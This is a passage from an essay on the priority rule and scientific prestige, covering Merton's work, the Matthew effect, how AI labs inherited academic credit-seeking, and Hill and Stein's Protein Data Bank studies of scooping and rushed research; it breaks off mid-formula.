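# Scientific prestige and the race to be first among AI researchers

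## How science rewards being first, and how AI research took over the system

Scientific prestige is a researcher's or research organisation's standing among other researchers. It builds up from credit, which is their recognition that a particular person or team produced a result, and from the prizes and positions that follow. Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever has priority, meaning whoever made it public first. Sociologists and philosophers of science call this norm the priority rule. Because of it, two teams that want the same result often enter a priority race, each trying to "scoop" the other, which is slang for publishing or announcing the result first.

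Research in artificial intelligence (AI) grew up under the same rule. Many of the people who built the research groups at today's AI companies trained in universities and kept their academic habits when they changed employers. How fast AI research would continue with less money depends partly on how strong those habits still are. The habits predate the field's commercial success and have to do with what a scientist can own.

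### Why scientists care about being first

The standard account comes from Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, who published it in a 1957 paper on priority disputes and refined it over the next thirty years. The owner of a field or a factory can keep other people out, but a scientist who does the same with a discovery has contributed nothing in the eyes of colleagues, who cannot check it or use it and may not know that it exists. So the scientist publishes, after which anyone may use the discovery for free and the scientist owns only the acknowledgement of having made it. Restating the argument in 1988, Merton called that acknowledgement the scientist's "sole property right" in the work.

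If recognition is the only property scientists have in their discoveries, they have good reason to be first and to make sure others know it, because a discovery that somebody else has already published earns much less recognition. Economists have since measured how much less. Merton thought that the other external rewards, such as salary, promotion and access to equipment and assistants, all derive from recognition by peers. He counted the pleasure of solving a problem separately, as an intrinsic reward. Concern with priority is then a normal response to the values of the profession, and scientists don't need to be especially vain to feel it.

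Scientists reward one another with citations. Anyone who uses a finding is expected to cite its source, and colleagues treat failure to do so as theft and call it plagiarism. Forms of recognition vary greatly in prestige. Merton put eras named after a person (Newtonian, Darwinian) at the top, the Nobel Prize some way below, then eponymous laws and constants, medals, academy memberships and named chairs, and the plain citation at the bottom. Even plain citations are scarce. In one twenty-year count that he reports, about 58 percent of the papers cited at least once had exactly one citation, and 0.3 percent had more than a hundred.

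Many investigators in the seventeenth century kept their results secret. The chemist Robert Boyle worried constantly about "philosophical robbery", by which he meant people taking ideas from manuscripts he had let circulate. Merton (1970), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, described how Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, persuaded such investigators to disclose their results by offering to print them quickly enough to secure their credit for being first.

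Merton wrote that essay to correct some reviewers of James Watson's *The Double Helix* (1968), a memoir of the discovery of the structure of DNA. They had taken Watson's open desire to win as a symptom of crowded modern science. Merton's counterexamples go back three centuries. When lightning killed a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Academy cancelled its meeting, Mikhail Lomonosov asked to present his own paper on electricity anyway, "lest it lose novelty". The mathematician Norbert Wiener rushed a note to the French Academy, but his rival had lodged the result there in a sealed envelope a day earlier. Isaac Newton wrote at least twelve drafts of a defence of his claim to have invented the calculus before Leibniz. Then, as president of the Royal Society, he appointed a committee to judge the matter, filled it with his supporters and anonymously wrote the preface to the second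 published report.

Merton attributed Newton's conduct to the pressure on him, not to weak character. The cases alone don't establish this, since vain scientists would have left much the same record. Better evidence is that colleagues and compatriots, who had no discovery of their own at stake, often started the accusations. Patriotism explains some of this, but probably not all, because people were also defending a rule they thought someone had broken. Merton also thought that the emphasis on originality could become harmful, and that it pushed some scientists into misconduct, such as faking evidence or hoarding their own data while freely using everyone else's.

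### The norm of humility

Scientists also expect one another to be modest. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described an inner conflict between this expectation and the expectation that they value originality. Scientists want colleagues to recognise their originality, but they are also supposed to insist on how little they have done. They can believe in both values without contradiction, but the values call for opposite behaviour, because claiming priority looks immodest and keeping quiet may mean losing it.

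As evidence, Merton noted that biographies describing a scientist as indifferent to priority tend to recount a priority battle not many pages later. A colleague called the surgeon William Halsted "overmodest about his work", but about twenty pages later the same book includes a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated all of another man's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by about six years. A eulogist wrote that the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot never thought of claiming priority, but thirty pages later Charcot claims it for the recognition of a form of goitre. Merton chose these few cases to make his point, and he offered the pattern only as a rule of thumb.

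If researchers feel bound to be modest, they will understate how much they care about credit, so what they say about their own motives is weak evidence. In a survey of eminent American scientists that Merton cites, rivalry was the second most commonly named motive, after personal curiosity. It probably mattered more to them than they said.

### Multiple discovery

All this hurry would be odd if each discovery were a feat that only one person could manage. Very often it isn't. In a multiple discovery, two or more people or teams find the same thing independently, sometimes within days of each other and sometimes years apart. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases in 1922, and historians have recorded thousands. The usual explanation is that once the necessary knowledge and tools have piled up, and enough people are looking at the problem, somebody will solve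 it. (Merton enjoyed pointing out that this explanation is itself a multiple discovery, which people had been making afresh for at least a century and a half.)

In a 1961 paper, Merton stated the idea in its strongest form. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which makes those made only once the exceptions that need explaining. This is very hard to test, because a defender can answer any apparent exception by supposing that a second discoverer was on the way and gave up. Merton was more careful two years later. He noted that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others worked on it and failed, so nobody can say how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

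When many able people are working on a problem, the first to solve it is often only slightly ahead of the next. Winning the race mainly changes the date of the discovery and the name attached to it. The world may get the result only a few months sooner, but being first brings the researcher most of the reward.

Merton thought it a fallacy to call the losers' work wasted, at least on hard problems. More independent attempts raise the chance that anybody finds the solution. A published result can also go unread, and a second version gives the idea another chance to be noticed. He put the limit at the point where one more attempt no longer appreciably raises the probability of success, though he admitted that he could not calculate where that point lies. A simple calculation, not Merton's own, illustrates the diminishing returns. If each team independently has a probability *p* of solving a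 problem, the chance that at least one of *n* teams solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 30 percent, two teams have a 51 percent chance and five have 83 percent, while a tenth team adds only about one percentage point. Nothing in the priority rule makes teams stop at Merton's limit, since each weighs its own chance of credit rather than how much it raises the overall chance of a solution.

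Multiple discoveries have also become less likely to cause disputes. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 of them. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92 percent led to a strenuous dispute over priority. The share was 72 percent in the eighteenth century and about the same in the early nineteenth, then fell to 59 percent in the later nineteenth century and 33 percent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton attributed the decline to scientists learning to expect others to make the same discovery, so that they no longer assumed a parallel result must be stolen. The real decline may have been smaller, because the oldest figure rests on few cases and old multiple discoveries are more likely to be remembered if they caused a dispute. Fewer disputes also need not mean less racing, since scientists who expect rivals have more reason to hurry.

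### The Matthew effect

When scientists do comparable work, a disproportionate share of the credit goes to those who are already recognized. *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton's 1968 paper, draws largely on interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with American Nobel laureates. Merton took the name from a line in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". Readers of a joint paper remember the famous author and take the rest for assistants. When several scientists make the same discovery independently, the better-known one tends to get most of the recognition. Before he was famous, one physics laureate found it irritating when a famous man got the credit for something he had also worked out. After becoming famous, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

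Laureates are fairly credible on this point because they are admitting to a gain they did not earn. But interviews cannot show how large the effect is. For that, there is a study of American physicists by the sociologist Stephen Cole, which Merton described in 1988. Cole compared papers of roughly equal quality, judged by how often other scientists later cited them, and found that those by physicists with bigger reputations were more likely to be cited within a year. Reputation presumably inflates later citations too, which makes them an imperfect measure of quality, but this flaw would make the advantage of a big name look smaller than it is.

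Recognition also brings better facilities and students, which lead to more work that earns recognition. Of the American Nobel laureates who were working in universities when they did their prize-winning research, 49 percent were at five universities, which together had less than 3 percent of the country's university teachers. Merton wondered why the concentration was not even greater. One of his guesses was that ambitious young researchers leave because they dislike working in the shadow of their masters.

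This means that an unknown researcher needs to be clearly first, because the credit for a tie goes to the better-known one. Famous researchers can do well from a tie, but they are still under pressure. Merton observed that eminent scientists rarely fall far below the rank they have reached, and that colleagues then expect each achievement to be followed by a greater one. Even scientists who seem to others to be at the top therefore feel they have further to go.

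### Who decides what came first

Merton mostly wrote as though there were a fact about who was first that scientists then quarrel over. Alan Gross, a scholar of scientific rhetoric at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Do Disputes over Priority Tell Us Anything about Science?* (1998) that there is no such fact. In his view, a discovery is a "retrospective social judgment", and scientists settle on a moment of discovery later, through how they read the published articles.

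His example is the long contest between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over TRF, a brain hormone that acts on the thyroid through the pituitary gland. In 1966 Schally's group reported isolating it from pigs. In 1969 the same group reported that the hormone had the same chemical and hormonal properties as a known small molecule, and in November of that year Guillemin's group published the structure of the sheep hormone, which it had worked out by mass spectrometry. Although the dates of the papers are not in doubt, the date of the discovery depends on whether one counts isolating the hormone, matching it to a known molecule or measuring its structure directly.

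Crease's *Priority battles* describes a similar dispute over dark energy, the name physicists give to whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe. A dozen years after the discovery, the dispute was still going on. The physicists agreed that they had discovered something but disagreed about when. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* states the usual rule that other scientists should credit whoever made the original discovery if the evidence is "accurate and compelling", but rivals can disagree for years about when the evidence became compelling.

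If Gross is right, Merton's account of the motive mostly holds up, because people can compete as hard for a verdict as for a fact, as figure skaters do. The figures on contested discoveries also hold up, because a dispute is an event that one can count. The claim that all discoveries are multiples is weaker, because somebody has to decide that two results are "the same", and that is the kind of judgment Gross had in mind.

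When readers decide who was first, researchers can be expected to do more than try to finish early. It also helps to publish a partial result under a broad claim, name it, promote it heavily and have respected people vouch for it. Merton applied the Matthew effect to how credit is divided after a discovery, but here a reputation can also influence who is judged to have been first.

### How the system entered AI companies

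For decades machine learning was mainly a university subject, and when companies began to want it they hired professors and their students. The 2012 ImageNet contest did the most to set this pattern. ImageNet was a collection of labelled photographs that academics had assembled, and it served as a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which researchers score and compare AI systems. Its organisers held a yearly contest and publicly ranked programs by how well they sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won in 2012 with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Within months Google bought the small company the three had formed, and they went to work at Google. At the end of 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, to run a new research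 laboratory.

The recruits kept publishing, both at the same conferences as before (in computer science, a leading conference counts for as much as a journal) and as preprints, which are dated papers that researchers make public before peer review. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. A preprint establishes priority as Oldenburg's quick printing did, but faster. In June 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted their paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. When they presented it at a conference that December, researchers who followed the field already knew whose work it was.

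Benchmarks let AI researchers turn part of Gross's judgment into a number, which most scientists can't do. The top score on a given day isn't open to interpretation, but people can still argue about whether the benchmark measures anything worthwhile, or whether a system had already seen the answers in its training data. Mathematicians have a comparable aid in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If a proof passes, mathematicians don't have to wait for referees to confirm that it holds. They may still have to ask whether the formal statement is the theorem people cared about, and Lean can't help them decide who deserves credit for the ideas.

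Companies later changed what they disclose. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. From about 2022 these labs increasingly announced their main advances by launching a model, often with a blog post and a table of benchmark scores instead of the full paper they would once have published. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT this way in November 2022. In March 2023 it published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave detailed exam and benchmark results but left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for the omissions.

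In Merton's terms this is a strange exchange, because the lab claims credit for a discovery it keeps to itself. In 1988 Merton had already noticed that scientists with commercial interests were becoming more secretive again, and he expected this to bring major change to the way science works if it lasted. Labs still win recognition, because outsiders can test a new model themselves and be persuaded that a lab got somewhere first without learning how. The older honours have been slower to reward unpublished work, and the 2024 Nobel Prizes that went to AI researchers were for work they had published. A launch also carries mainly the lab's name, whereas a paper names its authors, so individual researchers depend for their share of the credit on colleagues who happen to know who did what.

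## How to tell a wish for prestige from other motives

An announcement can earn a lab credit, customers and job applicants at once, so the announcement alone doesn't show which of these the lab's managers wanted. Predicting how fast research would continue with less money requires separating these motives, because only some of them would survive a fall in profits.

### Prestige and the motives that resemble it

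People can want prestige for itself, because they enjoy having it, or for what it brings. A researcher who wants credit because it leads to a better-paid job has a money motive, which weakens when those jobs disappear. A lab may likewise use its standing to attract funding or hire good people. If it wants the funding and staff to build products, falling profits remove the reason. If it wants them for a mission, it may well carry on, but because of the mission. Only a wish for prestige itself gives people a reason to continue that depends on neither profit nor a further aim.

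Credit can be useful to people who take no pleasure in it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, most of them in pure mathematics. One respondent had a couple of papers that were mainly write-ups of proofs an AI had discovered, and said the papers were good for their CV, "but I am not proud of them".

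Curiosity is the wish to know the answer. Curious people should be pleased when somebody else finds it, whereas people who wanted the credit have lost something. AI has recently put many mathematicians in this position. In a survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, one mathematician said, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another called the idea of an AI solving a problem they had worked on for a long time "devastating". But disappointment isn't proof of a wish for credit. A third respondent had used AI to settle a few research questions and was excited to understand the solutions, but missed the struggle of working them out. Somebody like that might be happy to solve a problem anonymously, which would not satisfy a person who wanted credit. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check, and mathematicians are not AI researchers,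 but the answers suggest that a person can have one of these motives without the others.

Belief in a mission is harder to separate from a wish for prestige. Someone who only wants a disease cured should welcome a rival's cure. But some people in AI think the outcome depends on who gets there first, because they trust their own organisation to be more careful than the others, so they may race as hard as anyone who wants credit. What a lab does after winning reveals more about its motive. A lab that wanted prestige has to announce the result to get any, whereas one that wanted to keep a dangerous capability out of careless hands may do better to say nothing, unless it needs the announcement to raise money or influence governments.

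Most people have several of these motives at once. Merton thought that scientists who were ashamed of wanting priority wrongly assumed that an action has a single motive, so that a wish for recognition must spoil the love of knowledge. In his view the joy of discovery and the wish for recognition are often closely linked, since the people who care most about an idea have the most to lose when somebody else gets the credit. *Incentives in Science*, by the economist Carolyn Stein (2024), quotes Charles Darwin's statement that "the ambition to be esteemed by my fellow naturalists" had much aided his love of natural science. To understand the pace of AI research, we can ask how much work people would still do if one reward shrank and the others stayed the same. That is more useful than asking which motive is the real one.

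### What researchers say about their motives

The simplest method is to ask people. In *What Makes Them Tick?*, Sauermann and Cohen (2010) used US government surveys from 2001 and 2003 to study 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who did research and development in companies. Respondents rated the importance of seven features of a job from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Intellectual challenge had the highest average rating (3.75), followed by independence (3.56), salary (3.49), opportunities for advancement (3.42), job security (3.40), responsibility (3.35) and contribution to society (3.25).

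Recognition wasn't on the list, so these figures can't show how much the respondents wanted it. Some who wanted it may have rated advancement highly instead. The averages are also close together and near the top of the scale. A respondent could give everything a 4, so the ratings reveal little about which items people would give up to get others.

Respondents who rated challenge and independence one standard deviation higher had 19 percent more patent applications, and those who rated salary one standard deviation higher had about 16 percent more. When Sauermann and Cohen compared colleagues within the same firm, the link with salary became much weaker, but the link with challenge and independence mostly remained. So personal motives seem to make a difference even among people who face the same company-wide incentives. However, the patent counts went back five years, to well before the first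 ratings, so success might have shaped what people said they cared about. This is less of a worry because changes in people's ratings between the two surveys had no relationship to their patenting.

In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) asked more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about their "taste for science", which covered the desire for independence, publishing, recognition by peers and basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry had less of this taste and cared more about salary. The suggestion that companies get the researchers who care least about credit probably applies poorly to AI, because company AI labs in the 2010s let their researchers go on publishing, so a student who wanted credit had less reason to avoid them.

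*Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* defines a "taste for science" as caring about challenge, independence and contribution to society, and leaves recognition out of the definition. Industrial scientists with a strong taste in that sense produced more novel patents, but because the definition omits recognition, this is not evidence about prestige. In *Fire in the Belly?*, Sauermann studied more than 10,000 American research and development employees and found that those at startups cared less about salary and job security, and more about independence and responsibility, than those at established firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all began as startups, so their early staff may have had similar priorities.

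No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask AI researchers how much they want credit. The nearest recent figures cover workers in general and come from *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Just over a quarter worked mainly for money and 17 percent for social status. Non-financial motives were about as common among high earners as among low earners. Social status is broader than credit from fellow researchers, so the 17 percent is at best a rough guide to how common the wish for prestige might be in a lab.

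Surveys probably understate the wish for recognition, because scientists expect one another to be modest. While Darwin was collecting documents to prove his priority, he wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that it was "miserable in me to care at all about priority". Sigmund Freud regretted finding that an earlier author had anticipated his ideas about a Michelangelo statue, and he blamed "unworthy and puerile motives" for his regret. Merton, who collected these confessions, also quotes the stress researcher Hans Selye. Selye said that all the scientists he knew well, himself included, were extremely anxious for recognition, and he wondered why they denied it. Anonymity makes such admissions easier, but people may still understate the motive because they like to think well of themselves. If few survey respondents say they want fame, that is therefore weak evidence that few do, and an open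 admission deserves more weight than a denial.

The best-known admission by an AI researcher is about the appeal of discovery more than fame. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation between Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark reminded the writer of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

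Hinton's answer is fairly credible, because it makes him look worse than the usual arguments would have. But he gave it in passing, when he expected no human-level AI before 2070 and the harm must have seemed remote. It is also ambiguous, since the sweetness of discovery could lie in learning something or in being the person who found it. Ten years later he said more plainly that researchers work on problems that arouse their curiosity, while company owners want short-term profits (Rogelberg, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, 2025). That explanation is also more flattering to researchers. And discovery did not keep him at Google, which he left in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. His remarks are decent evidence that a leading researcher can carry on for reasons other than money while expecting harm, but they are very weak evidence that the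 reason was prestige, and they don't show what motivates thousands of other employees.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, spoke at the same conference. He described a plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, including disease and poverty. A prepared talk like this helps a company recruit and requires no sacrifice, so it deserves less weight than Hinton's remark. DeepMind's sale to Google the year before is more informative, because the founders insisted on conditions that risked lowering the price. Google, which reportedly paid half a billion dollars, had to agree that nobody would use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence and that an ethics board would oversee the research.

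### The four tests

Four kinds of behavior suggest a wish for prestige: giving up money for credit, spending on results that can't be sold, speeding up when a rival is close to getting the credit, and continuing when there is no profit to be made. Each has at least one other possible explanation.

A researcher who takes a lower-paid job because it allows publishing gives up money for credit. But status often raises later pay, so the sacrifice may be an investment. For example, somebody who accepts $50,000 a year less for four years gives up $200,000, and recovers it (ignoring interest) if the added reputation raises their pay by $20,000 a year for ten years. A study could rule this out by following people's earnings long enough to see whether they catch up, or by looking at people who have little use for higher pay later because they are already rich or about to retire. Curiosity is another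 possible explanation, since jobs that allow publishing often allow more choice of projects. The best evidence would come from jobs that differ only in whether the researcher's name appears on the work.

Companies that do research for profit tend to follow demand. Stein lists studies of how drug developers respond to demographic change and seed developers to a warming climate. If a lab spends heavily on something nobody will buy, such as the proof of a theorem, demand for the proof can't be the reason. The lab may still want publicity, because a famous proof could persuade customers that its model is clever. It may also be training the model in skills it can sell. Publicity is an unlikely explanation if customers never hear about the result, or if advertising would have bought the same attention for far less. To rule out training, we would need to know whether the lab used anything from the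 project in its products. It also helps to know whose approval the lab wants, since a lab that mainly wants customers has little reason to spend months arguing with professors about whose proof came first.

A lab may speed up when a rival gets close because it wants credit, or because it could lose customers by launching late. Speeding up is better evidence of a wish for credit when the rival sells nothing, as with a university group, or when the result has no buyers. A lab that brings forward the announcement but not the product is also more likely to be after credit, though it may have investors in mind. Another check is to compare researchers under different amounts of competitive pressure. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, finish important projects faster but do them less well, and Stein reports that the loss of quality is smaller among researchers in less competitive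 posts. She takes this as a sign that competition is the cause. The comparison doesn't show whether they compete for credit itself or for the jobs that credit brings, because people in less competitive posts may need the credit less.

Researchers worked on neural networks, the method behind today's AI, for decades while slow hardware kept the results poor. For most of that time the work brought little money or prestige, so curiosity or stubborn belief explains their persistence better than a wish for prestige does. The fourth test can't separate these motives by itself, because curiosity and a sense of mission also keep people working without profit. Isolating prestige requires comparing tasks that are equally interesting and useful but earn different amounts of credit. If people keep doing the work that carries their names and drop the rest, they probably want the credit. Even without that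 comparison, the test sets an upper limit on the effect of prestige, which can explain no more than the work that continues without profit.

Each test has different rival explanations, so a case that meets several tests is much stronger than a case that meets one. Suppose a rich researcher close to retirement hears that a university team has nearly proved a theorem, spends a large sum to finish first, and announces the proof the same night. Future pay, sales and commercial rivalry can't explain this, and a researcher who was only curious could have waited a few weeks for the team's proof. Few real cases are so clear. The tests work best where little money is at stake, as with theorems, and worst on the training of expensive new models, where a lab that wants profit and a lab that wants prestige would do much the same thing.

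### How a person's motive can change a company's pace

Even if many AI researchers badly want credit, that doesn't necessarily make their employers move faster. Personal motives can affect a company's pace through the hours people work, the projects they choose, their threats to leave, and the ambitions of whoever controls the budget.

Longer hours are the most obvious of these channels, but probably a minor one. People in Sauermann and Cohen's sample worked 47 hours a week on average, and those who worked 59 could expect 87 percent more patent applications than those who worked 40. But people who rated intellectual challenge one point higher worked only about an hour more a week, and most of the other motives made no clear difference to hours. A wish to beat a rival might keep people at work longer than a liking for challenge does, but the survey had no question about that.

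The choice of project looks more important. Managers can't easily see how hard somebody is thinking, and a failed project may be nobody's fault, so they leave researchers much freedom. When Sauermann and Cohen controlled for hours worked, the links between motives and patents hardly changed. They concluded that motives mainly affect what people do with their time and how well they think, but they inferred this by elimination and measured neither directly. In an AI lab, a researcher who wants credit might pass up a dull improvement to the company's software for a problem that colleagues elsewhere are watching. The lab would then reach some results sooner and others later.

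Researchers who can easily find another job can bargain for computing power or permission to publish by threatening to leave. Credit strengthens their position because other employers can see who did the work. The lab therefore has a reason to keep doing research that its staff can be proud of, even if its managers care only about revenue. The threat is much weaker if profits fall across the industry, because rival labs would hire less and few universities could offer comparable computing power.

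The people who control the budget probably matter most, because frontier models are too expensive for researchers to train on their own. If Hinton is right that owners want profits and researchers want to satisfy their curiosity, a fall in profits would stop much of the work even if the researchers were keen to continue. But he knows researchers better than he knows owners. Owners who put up with years of losses are not simply after short-term profits. They may expect much larger profits later or want to be first. How far they could act on a wish to be first depends on who can overrule them. A founder who controls the votes can keep spending until the money runs out, whereas a chief executive who regularly needs new investors has to persuade them that the spending will be profitable.

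## Measuring what being first is worth, and what racing does to the work

How hard researchers race should depend on how much they lose by coming second. Economists who model research races usually assume that the winner takes everything, and many scientists believe it too, but until recently there was little evidence either way. The best evidence now comes from structural biology, the study of protein shapes, where *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures what a team loses when it is scooped.

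The field is a good place to study scientists who race for reasons other than profit. Nobody can patent the natural shape of a protein, and only about 15 percent of the scientists work for companies or nonprofit laboratories. Most of the others get credit for a new structure, along with any career benefits that credit brings.

### Finding races in a protein database

Races are hard to study because the loser often drops the project and leaves no record of it. Hill and Stein avoided this problem by using the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of more than 150,000 structures. To solve a structure, a team usually crystallizes the protein, fires X-rays at it and works out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Journals require the team to deposit the structure in the PDB before publication. The PDB keeps the deposit secret, usually for two to six months, and releases it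 when the paper appears, or after a year if no paper does. If two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either is public, neither can have copied the other's. The loser's work also stays on record even if no journal publishes it.

In one such race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, were both working on an enzyme that helps clear toxins. Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited a structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden did. Irvine's result came out in June and Leiden's in August. The structures were essentially identical, but Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

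Hill and Stein found 1,611 races like this between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects, and compared the winners and losers of each. A failed experiment or a slow referee can easily decide a race this close, and the two sides were similar. Their data were of almost equal quality. Winners came from top-50 universities slightly more often (28 percent against 22 percent), but their records and institutions predicted only about 6 percent more citations than the losers'. Adjusting for such differences, which could have skewed the comparison, hardly changed the results.

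### What the losers lose

Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations over five years than winning papers. Winning papers averaged about 29 citations, so the loss was about six, and the winner received 56 percent of the two papers' combined citations and the loser 44 percent. Losers were also 20 percent less likely to get into a top-ten journal and 24 percent less likely to write one of the year's most-cited papers, but their chance of publishing at all fell by only 2.6 percentage points. The loser of a typical race therefore keeps most of the reward, far more than in the standard models.

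Journal editors seem to cause most of the citation gap. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped one received about 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 percent once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal each appeared in. Leading journals ask referees to judge novelty. Some scooped papers got into journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90 percent of those papers were already under review when the rival's result came out.

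The gap also grew with the delay. Losing papers that came out within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those eight months behind lost about half. Some of the late papers may have been weaker to begin with, so the delay may not explain the whole loss.

Teams that heard about a rival's result before finishing their own had more opportunity to change their projects. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited by then. They tended to add more structures and write more about the protein's function, and they were more likely to use a known structure as a template for their own. Their citation gap was somewhat larger, at 28 percent, but many had turned a duplicate into a different, larger study.

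Reputation mattered more than being first. When teams of similar reputation raced, the winner got about 55 percent of the pair's citations. A well-known team that beat an obscure one got 65 percent, while an obscure team that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent. Coming first added about 5 points to an even split, and a better reputation added another 9 or 10. This is the Matthew effect, measured where both teams had found the same thing with data of about equal quality.

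In the five years after a race, scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations for their other papers than the winners did. The loss was 34 percent for novices, who had been publishing for seven years or less, and 16 percent for veterans. Scooped novices were also 12 percent less likely to publish again in the life sciences. The number of papers people wrote did not clearly change, so scooped scientists seem to have lost attention more than output. These effects are surprisingly large for one narrow defeat, but over ten years they were smaller and too imprecise to rely on.

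### Why the most promising projects come out worse

A scientist who fears being beaten to a result can publish sooner, and the work may suffer. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models this choice. Each scientist decides how much to invest in starting a project and then how long to improve it before publishing. More time makes the work better, but it also gives an unseen rival more time to publish first. Scientists can tell beforehand which projects will bring acclaim, so the most important projects attract the most rivals. People working on those projects know this and spend the least time improving their work.

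To test the model, they needed to know how promising each protein had looked before anyone solved it, so they predicted citations from facts available at the start, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. For quality, they combined three measures that authors can't inflate, because the PDB calculates or checks them itself: the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the data and the proposed shape, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

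Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. The promising ones were about 4 percentage points more likely to end in a race, from a base of about 6 percent. Teams finished them two and a half months sooner, when the usual time from collecting data to depositing a structure was about 1.8 years. The quality of the results was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality also dropped when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing promising proteins doesn't fully explain the difference.

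Promising proteins might be harder to solve, but allowing for their size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Publicly funded "structural genomics" groups provide a better check because they had less reason to race. Since the early 2000s, they have solved proteins in bulk to give other scientists a broad set of reference shapes. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, against 83 percent for other labs. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their work should have fallen just as much on promising proteins. Instead, it fell less steeply than at other labs, and they spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others. By comparing the two kinds of lab, Hill and Stein estimated that competition made teams finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

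The same comparison suggests that a wish for credit does not always speed science up. The structural genomics groups took about seven months on average to go from data to deposit, while the other labs took about twenty. The groups' proteins were somewhat simpler, but the groups also had no need to hold a structure back until a paper was ready. So credit made labs hurry when a rival might be close, but it also gave them a reason to delay releasing results.

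Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those expecting a rival said they would finish in 11 months, and the others said 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, by 3.4 percent on an index of six. When Hill and Stein asked researchers in nine other fields, from ecology to optics, the same questions, people in every field said they would finish sooner if they expected a rival. None of the fields was computer science, and respondents had nothing at stake in answering questions about imaginary projects. Real labs sped up less than the survey answers would suggest, although the PDB's dates leave out the months that teams spend growing crystals.

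Other scientists later recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, counting the best version of each structure that anyone eventually deposited. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and it usually meant starting again with new crystals, at roughly $120,000 a structure. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between about $2 billion and $7 billion since 1971, and they call the estimate conservative because it omits the cost of delay. It may still be too high, since improving equipment would have led to some of the repeats even without a race. The quality matters because drug designers need to see detail down to about 2.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 35 percent of the ordinary labs' structures fell short of that.

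### How an exaggerated fear can cause the rush

Structural biologists think being scooped is much more likely and more damaging than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. On average, they put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 percent and expected a scooped paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than its rival. Across the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the chance was 3 percent and the loss 21 percent. Because the question described an unusually good paper, the fairest comparison is with races in which one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the other learned early that it had lost. There the chance was 8 percent and the loss about 14 percent, so the citation estimate was even further off. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), Hill says of the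 respondents, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

Only 9 percent of the people emailed replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Scientists may also have been thinking of kinds of overlap that the PDB doesn't capture. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter, as a simple example with invented rates shows.

Suppose that the quality of a project after *t* years of polishing is 1 − e^(−*t*), so that it reaches 63 percent of its potential after one year and 86 percent after two. A rival may publish at any moment, at an average rate of once a year, so the chance that nobody has done so by time *t* is e^(−*t*). If a scooped team loses a share *s* of its reward, its expected reward is

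(1 − e^(−*t*)) × (1 − *s* + *s*·e^(−*t*)).

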